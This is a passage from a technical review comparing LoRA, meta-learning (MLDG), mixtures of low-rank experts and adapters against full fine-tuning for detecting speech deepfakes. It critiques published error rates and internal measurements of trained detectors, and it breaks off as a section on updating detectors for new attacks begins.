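Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, use an expansion to show what this objective rewards. For a small trial step,

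$$G(\theta - \alpha\nabla F) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla F\cdot\nabla G.$$

The last term lowers the loss when the two gradients point in similar directions, that is, when a step that helps with one group of attacks also helps with the other.

The original MLDG differentiates through the trial step, which requires second derivatives. Laakkonen and colleagues use a first-order version that needs less computation and keeps about half of this effect. The full method follows the gradient of the dot product, $H_G\nabla F + H_F\nabla G$, where $H_F$ and $H_G$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. The first-order version supplies only $H_G\nabla F$. The two terms are equal on average because the program assigns the groups at random.

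The expansion describes their experiment only roughly, because they take the trial step with Adam, whose first step moves every parameter by about the learning rate. That rate was 0.001, a hundred times the peak learning rate in their ordinary training.

LoRA reduces the method's memory use. At rank 4, the program copies 1.23 million parameters for the trial step, whereas full fine-tuning would require copying all 317.8 million.

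The table shows the error rates with MLDG. The last column gives the average for the same LoRA set-up with ordinary training.

| Rank | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | FakeAVCeleb | In-The-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | Average | Average, ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.68% | 4.91% | 4.90% | 3.26% | 13.96% | 16.02% | 7.29% | 11.50% |
| 4 | 0.36% | 4.33% | 4.33% | 2.30% | 8.53% | 13.39% | 5.54% | 10.18% |
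| 8 | 0.38% | 3.31% | 5.03% | 3.71% | 9.61% | 15.82% | 6.31% | 8.22% |
| 16 | 0.42% | 4.07% | 4.91% | 9.10% | 11.55% | 16.39% | 7.74% | 8.29% |

The paper prints 6.25% as the rank-8 average, but the six entries average 6.31%.

At rank 4, MLDG nearly halved the average error, from 10.18% to 5.54%. Almost all of that gain came from ASVspoof 5, FakeAVCeleb and ASVspoof 2021 LA. The 2021 LA set reuses the 2019 evaluation attacks, so the improvement on it, from 10.50% to 4.33%, mostly comes from handling transmission better. On the 2021 DF set, which has over 100 attacks, MLDG made almost no difference at three ranks and raised the error at rank 2. It is odd that an objective designed for unseen attacks helped so little on the set with the most attacks.

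Chance could also explain some of the gain, because Laakkonen and colleagues report only one MLDG result per rank. Excluding ASVspoof 5, the rank-4 MLDG detector has an average error of 3.97%, compared with 3.65% for the best of their five ordinary rank-8 runs. At rank 8, most of MLDG's apparent reduction in ASVspoof 5 error, from 21.05% to 15.82%, came from an unlucky baseline run, since ordinary LoRA averaged 16.17% over five seeds. The 12.6-point gain on ASVspoof 5 at rank 4 is harder to attribute to chance, since the standard deviation between seeds was 2.6 points at rank 8.

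Laakkonen and colleagues conclude that combining LoRA with MLDG is the key to generalisation. They did not train a fully fine-tuned model with MLDG, so their experiments cannot establish this. MLDG might help any detector equally, in which case LoRA would only reduce the resources needed for training.

### The same objective without LoRA

Qin, Lee and Tu (2026) come closest to running the missing control in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*. They trained XLS-R detectors on the same six attacks and mention neither LoRA nor freezing, so they presumably trained every parameter. They made a noisy copy of each attack's clips and treated it as a separate domain, which gave them 12 domains. The fair baseline for MLDG is therefore pooled training on the same clips, including the noisy copies. The means below cover the 2021 DF, In-The-Wild, Fake-or-Real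 and Codecfake datasets.

| Training | AASIST, In-The-Wild | AASIST, mean | Conformer, In-The-Wild | Conformer, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, no added noise | 10.46% | 11.51% | 7.79% | 11.49% |
| Pooled, added noise | 7.21% | 9.89% | 7.97% | 9.56% |
| MLDG, added noise | 8.43% | 10.89% | 6.47% | 9.09% |
| Pooled, added noise, SAM | 6.62% | 9.71% | 8.84% | 9.75% |
| MLDG, added noise, shifted trial step | 7.06% | 8.34% | 5.96% | 8.40% |

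With AASIST, standard MLDG did worse than pooled training on three of the four test sets. With the Conformer back end, it did better on two and worse on the other two. Neither result resembles the near-halving that Laakkonen and colleagues found with LoRA.

The low-rank restriction may make MLDG work better, or noise in the training audio may already provide much of what MLDG would add. Laakkonen and colleagues describe no added noise, and one of their largest gains was on transmitted speech, where noise in training is known to help. Training both LoRA and full fine-tuning with and without MLDG, with noise added in every run and several seeds for each setup, could distinguish between these explanations.

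The last row of the table raises doubts about why MLDG helps at all. In this version, Qin and colleagues shift the end of the trial step back towards higher loss on the meta-train attacks. The effective step size is

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha - \frac{\rho}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert},$$

where ρ sets the size of the shift. With their settings, α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, it is negative whenever the gradient's length is below 10. In those steps the detector gets slightly worse at the meta-train attacks before the meta-test, which is the opposite of rehearsing adaptation. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the detector less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) pursues that goal directly, by nudging the parameters towards higher loss and computing the training gradient there. But SAM with pooled attacks did less well than the shifted version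 of MLDG, so splitting up the attacks probably helps too. All these results come from one seed.

More varied training data did not make standard MLDG much more useful. In *DGS-MLDG*, Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026) treated 22 attacks from three datasets as domains and again adapted the speech model without LoRA. MLDG lowered the mean error on five cross-corpus sets by only 2.5% compared with pooled training. On ASVspoof 5, whose training attacks were among the 22, it raised the error from 8.57% to 9.69%.

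Qin and colleagues blame conflicting gradients. In their conflict-aware paper, they report that the meta-train and meta-test gradients pointed in opposing directions in over 43% of training steps. They therefore subtract the part of the meta-test gradient that opposes the meta-train gradient, which increased the gain over pooled training from 2.5% to 5.3% in the 22-attack experiment.

They also argue that MLDG works only if the meta-train and meta-test attacks differ enough, but their main evidence is flawed. They compared two detectors that both used three ASVspoof 5 attacks for meta-train. The one that used three other ASVspoof 5 attacks for meta-test reached 67.08% accuracy on the ASVspoof 2019 development set, while the one that used three ASVspoof 2019 attacks reached 95.04%. The development set contains the same attacks as the ASVspoof 2019 training set, although they call it entirely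 unseen, so the second detector had trained on three of the attacks it was tested on. This overlap could explain its high accuracy without any benefit from the difference between the meta-train and meta-test attacks.

### Several LoRA modules and a router

A mixture of LoRA experts attaches several LoRA modules, called experts, to the same weight matrix. A small router decides how much each contributes. For an input *x*, the layer computes

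$$h = Wx + \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,B_iA_i\,x, \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_g x + \varepsilon).$$

The router multiplies *x* by a trained matrix $W_g$ to get one score per expert, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The random noise ε makes the router less likely to settle on one expert too early. *S*(*x*) is the set of experts in use. In their companion paper, Laakkonen and colleagues tried sparse mixtures, which use the two experts with the highest weights, and dense mixtures, which use all the experts.

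The experts in this design are meant to learn to recognise different traces, but the design does not assign them to particular attacks. *Adaptive Mixture of Low-Rank Experts for Robust Audio Spoofing Detection* instead fine-tunes a shared model, trains a separate LoRA module for each attack type, and uses a gating network to select the relevant modules for each clip.

Laakkonen and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on ASVspoof 2019 LA, with three, five or seven experts of rank 4 or 8. The best, a dense mixture of three rank-8 experts, had an average error of 6.08% on the same six test sets as before, compared with 8.22% for a single rank-8 LoRA and the corrected 9.55% for full fine-tuning. But the 12 mixtures averaged 7.75%, and four of them did worse than the single LoRA, so a developer who chose a mixture without seeing the test results could easily have picked one of those four.

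The group then trained the best mixture and the single LoRA with five seeds each. On ASVspoof 5, the mixture averaged 18.81% and the single LoRA 16.17%, with standard deviations of 2.68 and 2.60 points. In the first comparison, the mixture had led on this dataset, 16.75% to 21.05%. The reversal is not strong evidence for the single LoRA either, because the 2.6-point gap is about 1.6 times its standard error. On the other datasets, the mixture often had a slightly lower average.

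A single LoRA of similar size would have been a useful control. If the router always weighted the three rank-8 experts the same way, they would add up to one LoRA of rank 24 at most. Using a rank-24 LoRA with AASIST would mean training about 5.2 million parameters, against 5.8 million for the mixture. Comparing the two would show whether the router helps or the detector just benefits from a higher rank. The companion paper doesn't provide this control, because its largest single LoRA has rank 8.

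Error rates can vary widely even when the number of trained parameters hardly changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Attention Design Choices Matter*, kept the same rank-16 LoRA on XLS-R and altered only the attention layers of the back end, a later version of AASIST. Each detector had between 2.51 and 2.57 million trained parameters and was run with five seeds. The detectors' average error over five test sets ranged from 8.99% to 13.46%. The worst detector combined two changes that had each lowered the error when used alone. These small back-end changes affected the error more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning did in most published comparisons.

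This experiment also adds to the limited evidence on learning rates. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA at 0.0001, ten times the rate in the cross-corpus comparisons, but their unmodified detector still had an error of 16.49% on In-The-Wild. A higher rate is evidently not enough for LoRA to generalise well, though their training recipe also differs in other ways.

### MoLEx

In *MoLEx*, Pan, Bhupendra and Wu (2025) used much larger mixtures with WavLM. Their detector keeps the first 12 of the model's 24 transformer blocks and adds 12 rank-32 experts alongside the feed-forward step in each block. The router selects four experts at a time. Another module combines the outputs of all 12 blocks, and a small recurrent network classifies the result.

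The detector's EER on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set was 5.56% without data augmentation. This is a same-corpus test, since the detector also trained on ASVspoof 5, but it is demanding because the contributors who made the attacks tested them on stand-in detectors (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

MoLEx trains 51.3 million of its 376 million parameters, or 14%. That is about 40 times as many as Laakkonen and colleagues train with rank-4 LoRA and AASIST. The 376 million appears to include the 12 WavLM blocks that the detector leaves out, since it implies 325 million frozen parameters. Without those blocks, the trained share would be nearly a quarter.

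Pan and colleagues also added a term to the loss. For each active expert, with *M* as the product of its two matrices, the term is

$$\lVert MM^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2,$$

which measures how far $MM^{\top}$ is from the identity matrix *I*. A rank-32 product cannot match an identity matrix with 1,024 rows. The term is smallest when all 32 of the expert's directions have a strength of exactly 1, so it pushes the expert to use its full rank. It also fixes the size of the expert's change to the model, which ordinary LoRA leaves to training.

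The table shows how the error on ASVspoof 5 depends on this term and on the number of experts.

| Experts used, of those available | Rank | Extra loss term | EER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 32 | no | 15.44% |
| 4 of 12 | 32 | no | 16.92% |
| 4 of 12 | 16 | no | 7.75% |
| 4 of 12 | 8 | no | 7.04% |
| 4 of 12 | 32 | yes | 5.56% |
| 4 of 12 | 16 | yes | 6.80% |
| 4 of 12 | 8 | yes | 7.51% |
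| 2 of 6 | 32 | yes | 6.30% |
| 12 of 12 | 32 | yes | 5.78% |

The drop in error from 15.44% with one expert to 5.56% with the full system can't be credited to the mixture of experts alone, because the full system also has the extra loss term, and without that term 12 experts did slightly worse than one. Pan and colleagues do not report a single expert trained with the term, so the gain could come from the term alone or from its combination with several experts. WavLM with 12 blocks and no experts had an error of 9.62%, well below the single expert's, which suggests that something went wrong in training the rank-32 experts without the term. The router's selection of experts mattered little in the full system, since using all 12 raised the error by only 0.22 points.

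Pan and colleagues describe their result as comparable to the 5.5% error of a fully fine-tuned WavLM detector with data augmentation. *Learn from Real* (Zhu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that figure for a system with an extra stage of self-supervised training on real speech, so it is not a plain baseline for full fine-tuning. Another fine-tuned WavLM detector in the same comparison had an error of 17.08%.

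MoLEx looks less exceptional when compared with earlier results. Firc and colleagues reached 4.49% on ASVspoof 5 by fully fine-tuning XLS-R with AASIST, and El Kheir and colleagues reached 5.97% with an adapter of only 3.17 million parameters. These systems differ from MoLEx in front end and training recipe, but their results don't suggest that a light detector needs 144 experts.

MoLEx also did worse on older datasets than on ASVspoof 5. The same trained detector had an error of 34.49% on ASVspoof 2019 LA and 40.34% on ASVspoof 2021 LA. A version trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA instead had an error of 9.60% on In-The-Wild, within the range of published results for full fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues later added experts to adapt the detector to the older data.

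### Experts without the low-rank limit

Daumain, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Supervised Speech Models to Mixture-of-Experts for Robust Anti-Spoofing*, tested whether experts work better when they are small. They trained WavLM detectors on 1.4 million clips from six datasets, adding noise, reverberation and compression, and tested them on 14 datasets. Some mixtures had LoRA experts in an otherwise frozen model. In others, each expert was a full copy of the feed-forward layers, and the rest of the model was also trained.

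| Detector | Trained parameters | Mean EER over 14 test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 178 million | 5.46% |
| Four full-size experts per layer | 329 million | 4.81% |
| Four LoRA experts per layer, ranks 8 to 64 | 2 to 16 million | 6.66% to 6.84% |

The LoRA mixtures did worse than ordinary full fine-tuning at every rank, and an eightfold increase in rank lowered the error by only 0.14 points. Any protection against overfitting from training few parameters did not make up for the lost flexibility. Such protection may matter less here because the training set has 55 times as many clips as ASVspoof 2019 LA, and because some of the test sets come from the same datasets as the training clips.

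As Daumain and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expert size, because the full-size version also trained the attention layers. The advantage of full-size experts over ordinary full fine-tuning is also less certain than it appears in the table, since 4.81% is the best result from 15 configurations that averaged 5.27%. The experts did not clearly specialise in particular synthesisers, so if the mixtures do help, it is probably not because each expert handles its own kind of attack.

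### Pretraining on fake speech

In *Wav2DF-TSL*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued XLS-R's pretraining with about 3,000 hours of fake speech. They took most of it from ASVspoof 5 and generated 810 hours themselves with seven synthesis and conversion systems. They kept the original pretraining task, so the clips needed no labels.

Hao and colleagues added a training stage before fine-tuning the whole detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA. In the extra stage they trained all the parameters, LoRA modules, convolutional adapters, or both kinds of module together. The adapters, like those of El Kheir and colleagues, place convolutions inside a bottleneck. Since the whole detector was fine-tuned afterwards, the results can be used to compare what was trained in the extra stage. The averages cover ASVspoof 2019 LA, both ASVspoof 2021 sets and In-The-Wild.

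| Trained during the extra pretraining | Average EER | In-The-Wild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra pretraining | 3.38% | 9.42% |
| All parameters | 3.31% | 8.58% |
| LoRA, four ranks | 3.48% to 3.81% | 9.36% to 10.18% |
| Convolutional adapters, four widths | 2.85% to 3.26% | 7.88% to 8.81% |
| LoRA and convolutional adapters | 2.83% | 7.76% |

Training on the fake speech seems to have helped little by itself. When Hao and colleagues trained all the parameters on it, the average error fell by only 0.07 points, and when they used LoRA, the error rose at every rank. They saw clear gains only with convolutional adapters.

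Hao and colleagues suggest that adapters help because they leave the pretrained weights unchanged during the extra pretraining and so preserve what the model has already learned. But LoRA also leaves those weights unchanged, and it did not help. A simpler explanation is that the convolutions themselves are useful. They remain in the finished detector, adding 28 million parameters in the best version, and El Kheir and colleagues found that convolutional adapters can improve detection without any pretraining on fake speech. Hao and colleagues did not test adapters without the extra pretraining, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the adapters and how much from the data.

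Some of the improvement on the ASVspoof sets could also come from training on the same speakers who appear in those sets. Hao and colleagues generated part of their fake speech from VCTK, the speech corpus from which ASVspoof 2019 takes its speakers. Shared speakers would not explain the gain on In-The-Wild.

Their final experiments compare full fine-tuning with training only the adapters and the back end, both after the same extra pretraining. These detectors also have a router that combines features from different transformer blocks. The average error was 2.44% with full fine-tuning and 2.72% with the lighter method, which trained 38.2 million parameters. Most of the gap came from In-The-Wild, where the errors were 6.83% and 7.64%, a difference that a change of seed could produce.

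With the front end frozen after the extra pretraining, the error on In-The-Wild was 10.65%, compared with the 4.94% that Beheshti and colleagues reached using a frozen XLS-R and no extra pretraining. Although they used test data to choose blocks, the gap still suggests that the choice of blocks used as input to the classifier can matter more than thousands of hours of additional fake speech.

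## Theory and measurements inside trained models

It is still unclear from error rates whether changing a speech model less makes it better at detecting unseen attacks. There are theoretical arguments on both sides, mostly from work on images and text. A few groups have also measured what training changed inside detectors, but so far only in detectors that use LoRA.

### Why a small update might generalise better

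One argument is that full fine-tuning damages useful pretrained features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved this for a simple linear model. A pretrained matrix *E* turns an input *x* into features *Ex*, and a new final layer *v* combines them into a prediction, $v^\top Ex$. With a squared-error loss over training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient for *E* is

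$$\nabla_E L = 2\sum_i (v^\top E x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

For any direction *u* at right angles to every training input, $x_i^\top u$ is zero, so the gradient does not change *Eu*. Training therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, while the final layer adapts to the changed features. On an unfamiliar input, the final layer applies its adapted weights to features that training did not change, which causes errors.

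The proof that a frozen model does better on unfamiliar data assumes that the pretrained features are almost ideal for the task and that the test data contain directions missing from the training data. Kumar and colleagues then tested image classifiers on ten datasets that differed from the training data. Full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, and training only the final layer averaged 66.2%. On familiar data, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 85.1% compared with 82.9%. It was also more accurate on the two test sets built to resemble the training data closely.

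They remedied this by training the final layer first, with the rest frozen, and then fine-tuning everything. This gave the best average on both familiar data (85.7%) and unfamiliar data (68.9%). In a test on animal photographs, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary full fine-tuning did. Since the remedy still trains every parameter, the harm seems to depend on how far the features move, and training fewer parameters is only one way to limit that. Laakkonen and colleagues trained XLSR-53 and AASIST jointly from the start, which according to the theory can cause this harm. Training AASIST first would take little extra compute and make the comparison with LoRA fairer to full fine-tuning.

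The theorem does not cover LoRA. The random matrix *A* in LoRA mixes input directions, so LoRA's updates also change the features of inputs unlike the training data.

Speech results fit the theory only partly. Laakkonen's frozen front end beat full fine-tuning on three of the five datasets other than the training corpus, but El Kheir's lost on all three cross-corpus sets. The final block of XLSR-53, which feeds AASIST, may be too far from ideal for detection. Beheshti and colleagues took features from four blocks of a frozen XLS-R and report an average error of 5.07% on four cross-corpus sets, compared with 6.60% for LoRA trained with MLDG, the meta-learning objective that simulates unseen attacks. But full fine-tuning evidently need not ruin the features. They also list a fully fine-tuned XLS-R detector that draws on all the layers, and its error was lower than theirs on both In-The-Wild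 (4.78% against 4.94%) and the 2021 DF set (1.53% against 3.23%).

### How few dimensions a task needs

A second argument is that the useful changes lie in few dimensions, so a small update loses little. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training text models under the constraint

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

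where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained parameters, *P* is a fixed random projection and *z* contains only *d* trainable numbers. They looked for the smallest *d* that reached 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, 207 numbers were enough to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 were enough for a similar task with about 100 times as much training data. Harder tasks needed more.

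The 90% criterion is too lax for detecting fakes. A detector with a 0.3% error rate is 99.7% accurate, and 90% of that is 89.7%, or a 10.3% error rate. The last few points of accuracy, which matter most here, might need many more dimensions.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also derived a bound on the test error. With *m* training examples,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right).$$

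This bound appears to favour small updates, but it assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for unseen attacks. It also applies only to training inside a fixed random subspace, whereas LoRA's subspace changes as *A* is trained. Rank-4 LoRA with AASIST trains 1.23 million parameters on 25,380 clips, so $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows any result unless the hidden constant is very small.

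Laakkonen and colleagues apply the argument to speech, hypothesizing that restricting the update to low rank keeps a detector from overfitting to the attacks it has seen. Their results with ordinary training give this hypothesis little support, since the lowest ranks did worst on average.

### Why a small update might miss too much

A low-rank update can respond to only a few input directions, so it may miss some of the faint traces that synthesis leaves. Hao and colleagues explain LoRA's poor results in their extra pretraining on fake speech this way. They consider rank 8, with 1.25 million parameters, too small to capture complex traces. Their best convolutional adapter was far larger, but an even larger one did worse.

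In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained it on code and mathematics, and searched for a good learning rate for each method separately. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the best LoRA, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. When they trained on a smaller set of questions and answers about code, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, but rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

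Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning had changed the weights during the long training on code. Reproducing 90% of the variation in that change would take a rank 10 to 100 times as high as people usually choose for LoRA. Much of the change may be incidental, though, so the useful part could still be low-rank. They point out that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning does not find it, and that adding small random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of variation.

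Detecting fake speech is a much narrower task than writing programs, so it may need a lower rank. Two of their practical findings could matter more for detectors. LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning, whereas the main detection studies used the same rate for both. LoRA on the attention matrices alone also did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, which Laakkonen and colleagues left unchanged. Both findings suggest that LoRA could do better in detection than published comparisons show, though the first conflicts with the result for the audio language model, which worked best at a low learning rate.

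### Does LoRA preserve what the model knew?

Biderman et al.'s finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning supports small updates. After the long training on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on general tests of common sense and science, and rank-256 LoRA averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 61.6% for LoRA.

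In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked in the weights of language models for the cause of forgetting. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions, each with a strength called its singular value. LoRA often added strong new directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", that were nearly at right angles to all the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions among a matrix's ten strongest directions, and mostly adjusted existing directions slightly.

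They then tested whether the intruders cause forgetting. In one model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its original strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect was specific to the intruders.

LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in most of their experiments, even when both were equally accurate on the new task, but it caused more when the learning rate was high. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of earlier ability with ordinary LoRA. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how much of its earlier ability a pretrained model keeps.

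It is also unclear how much forgetting matters to a detector. These studies measured forgetting on general knowledge tests or on the original pretraining task. A detector doesn't have to predict masked speech, so losing that ability hurts detection only if the features lost with it would have helped recognise new attacks. Testing this would require measurements on speech models.

### How meta-learning changes a LoRA adapter

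Kukanov and colleagues made the most detailed measurements inside fake speech detectors. They compared ordinary pooled training with MLDG for rank-16 LoRA adapters trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. Using five random seeds for each method gave them five matched pairs of detectors with the same architecture, training data and number of parameters.

They wanted to know how widely the important part of each update was spread. Let $\Delta_p$ be the distance that LoRA parameter *p* moved during training. Let $F_p$ be the average squared gradient of the loss for that parameter, which estimates how sensitive the loss is to it. The parameter's share of the importance is

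$$\pi_p = \frac{F_p\,\Delta_p^2}{\sum_q F_q\,\Delta_q^2},$$

so a parameter counts for a lot only if it moved and the loss depends on it. The spread is then

$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p \log \pi_p\Big).$$

*R* equals *N* if *N* parameters share the importance equally, and 1 if one parameter has all of it. Each adapted matrix has 32,768 LoRA parameters, and *R* averaged 3,410 with ordinary training and 3,456 with MLDG. The two objectives therefore spread the update almost equally widely overall, but they differ when the matrices are separated by type.

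| Matrix | *R*, ordinary training | *R*, MLDG | Change | Change, lower 12 blocks | Change, upper 12 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 3,174 | 2,559 | −19.4% | −10.9% | −33.0% |
| Key | 2,912 | 2,350 | −19.3% | −13.5% | −30.8% |
| Value | 3,768 | 4,015 | +6.6% | +15.3% | −3.0% |
| Output | 3,787 | 4,901 | +29.4% | +42.2% | +15.8% |

The overall change had the same direction in all five seeds for the query, key and output matrices, but in only three for the value matrix. Kukanov and colleagues estimated $F_p$ on six datasets, using 1,000 real and 1,000 fake clips from each, and the average changes had the same signs on all six. This agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would give, because the adapters were the same each time and only the clips changed.

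The narrowing in the query and key matrices was limited to the part of the update that affects the loss. When Kukanov and colleagues left out $F_p$ and measured only how far the parameters moved, MLDG spread the update 12% to 17% more widely in all four types of matrix.

The result therefore depends on $F_p$. A clip that the detector classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradients, so difficult clips dominate the estimate, and different clips may be difficult for the two detectors. Kukanov and colleagues also multiplied the LoRA matrices together and measured the spread of the resulting weight change, which requires no clips. MLDG again narrowed the query and key changes, by about 11%, and widened the output changes, by 15%, which makes the weakness in $F_p$ less worrying.

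The paper suggests that MLDG settles on a compact attention pattern that works across attacks, and that a widely spread output update keeps the detector from relying on a few shortcuts, such as compression or silence. At one point it presents this as the reason MLDG generalises better, but its conclusion calls the causal link "a hypothesis for future work". The conclusion's description is the right one, because the methods section announces a correlation between these measurements and error rates on unfamiliar data, but the results don't include one. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the rearrangement improves detection or merely accompanies some other effect of MLDG.

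In one experiment on the detectors' behaviour, Kukanov and colleagues added small random changes to the LoRA parameters and measured how much the scores on In-The-Wild varied. When the changes were 1% of the parameters' overall size, the variance was 0.56 for ordinary training and 0.11 for MLDG. This fits the earlier suggestion that MLDG helps partly by making a detector less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. However, the ordinary detector may have a higher variance because its scores cover a wider range, since doubling every score would quadruple the variance without changing the error rate.

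Both sets of adapters had the same rank, and the set trained to generalise had the wider raw update, so these results don't support simply preferring small updates.

### Singular values and effective rank in mixtures

Laakkonen and colleagues used a simpler measurement to find that the query and key matrices changed much only in the last blocks. They plotted the largest singular value of each expert in a mixture of seven rank-8 LoRA experts. This value is the most that the expert can amplify any input direction. MLDG also narrowed the query and key updates most in the upper blocks, but the two findings concern different properties. A large singular value means that an expert can make a strong change, but it doesn't measure how many directions the expert affects or whether detection depends on the change. The router also scales each expert's contribution, so an expert with a large singular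 value may still have little influence.

For each expert in MoLEx, the WavLM detector with 12 experts per block, Pan and colleagues counted the singular values above a threshold and called this count the effective rank. The table gives the average effective rank for experts trained without the extra loss term that pushes each expert to use its full rank.

| Allocated rank | Effective rank, threshold 0.01 | Effective rank, threshold 0.001 |
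| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 18 | 55 |
| 32 | 7 | 26 |
| 16 | 4 | 13 |

With the extra term, every expert used its full rank at both thresholds. Pan and colleagues conclude that ordinary training wastes much of the allocated rank. The same figures could also support the view that detection needs few dimensions. Both conclusions are uncertain because the threshold is an absolute number. If every entry of a rank-32 expert were ten times as large, its count at the 0.01 threshold would rise from 7 to 26, although the relative strengths of its directions would not change.

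Effective rank also does not predict the error rate. Without the extra term, the rank-32 experts had a higher effective rank than the rank-16 experts (7 versus 4) but more than twice the error rate on ASVspoof 5. Shuttleworth and colleagues similarly found that effective rank could not explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning behave differently in language models.

### What the router responds to

Pan and colleagues also mapped the average weight the router gave each expert over all the clips in a dataset. The maps for ASVspoof 2019 LA and the two 2021 sets were nearly identical, while those for other datasets looked different. They infer that the router uses the same experts for related attacks and different ones for new kinds of synthesis.

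The 2021 sets added telephone transmission and compression, and the maps show that these hardly affected the router. But the three datasets also share speakers and studio recordings, so the router may be responding to those. Pan and colleagues say the 2021 DF set contains the same 13 attacks as the 2019 evaluation set, but it has over 100. A router that distinguished attacks well should probably have produced a different map for it.

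Some differences between the maps may only reflect how the experts are numbered. Pan and colleagues trained separate detectors for DFADD and Fake-or-Real, two further collections of fake speech, and apparently used them to make the maps for those datasets. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so expert 3 in one detector has no connection with expert 3 in another. In-The-Wild allows a fairer comparison because the detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 also processed it, but it differs from the ASVspoof sets in speakers and recording conditions as well as attacks. Separate maps for each attack within one dataset, with the same speakers throughout, would be more informative.

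### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning from the inside

All these measurements describe a single LoRA detector or compare one with another. None compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether LoRA preserves more of the pretrained speech model or whether doing so helps detect unseen attacks.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) offers the nearest comparison in speech, though on tasks other than fake speech detection. It measured how similar the features of HuBERT-Base, a 12-block speech model, remained to their pretrained state after adaptation. With LoRA in every block, the similarity stayed above 0.9 up to the ninth block and then fell sharply. A version fine-tuned without LoRA also showed marked drops in the first two blocks. If detectors behave the same way, LoRA may keep the early processing of sound closer to its pretrained state, which could either protect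 useful features or prevent the model from picking up faint signs of fake speech.

*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) offers a design that speech researchers could copy. It compares the pretrained, fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions of each model block by block, on held-out data and with three seeds. Its similarity measure is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

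where *X* and *Y* contain the centred features that two versions produce for the same inputs. The value is 1 if the features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Applied separately to familiar and unseen attacks, this could test Kumar's prediction that full fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs more.

Establishing a cause would require an intervention like Shuttleworth's. A researcher could scale back the weight changes in a finished detector, replacing $W_0 + \Delta W$ with $W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W$ for λ below 1, and retest it on unseen attacks. If this improved a fully fine-tuned detector but not a LoRA detector, that would be direct evidence that full fine-tuning had moved the model too far.

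## Experiments in updating a detector for new attacks

New speech generators keep appearing, so detectors need regular updates. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new fakes can make the detector worse at catching older ones, which criminals can still use. Parameter-efficient methods leave the speech foundation model unchanged, but in published experiments they reliably prevent forgetting only if the old adapter is also kept unchanged. The system then has to choose which adapter to use for each clip.

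### Four ways to update

The safest option is to retrain on all the old and new clips together. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), which deals with images, describes retraining either from the detector's current weights or from the pretrained ones. Either way, the training set grows with every new generator, and the laboratory has to keep all its old data.

A laboratory can use less computation by continuing to train on the new clips alone, updating either the whole model or an existing adapter. It can also train a separate adapter for each new dataset, or use replay, which mixes a sample of old clips into the new training data.

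*Rehearsal with Auxiliary-Informed Sampling for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Febrinanto, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options on XLS-R with AASIST, apparently training every parameter. The detector was trained on five datasets, one after another, in the order of the columns below. VCC 2020 comes from a voice conversion contest, CFAD is in Chinese, and the last dataset contains fake speech from OpenAI's text-to-speech service. The figures are error rates after the final update, averaged over three runs.

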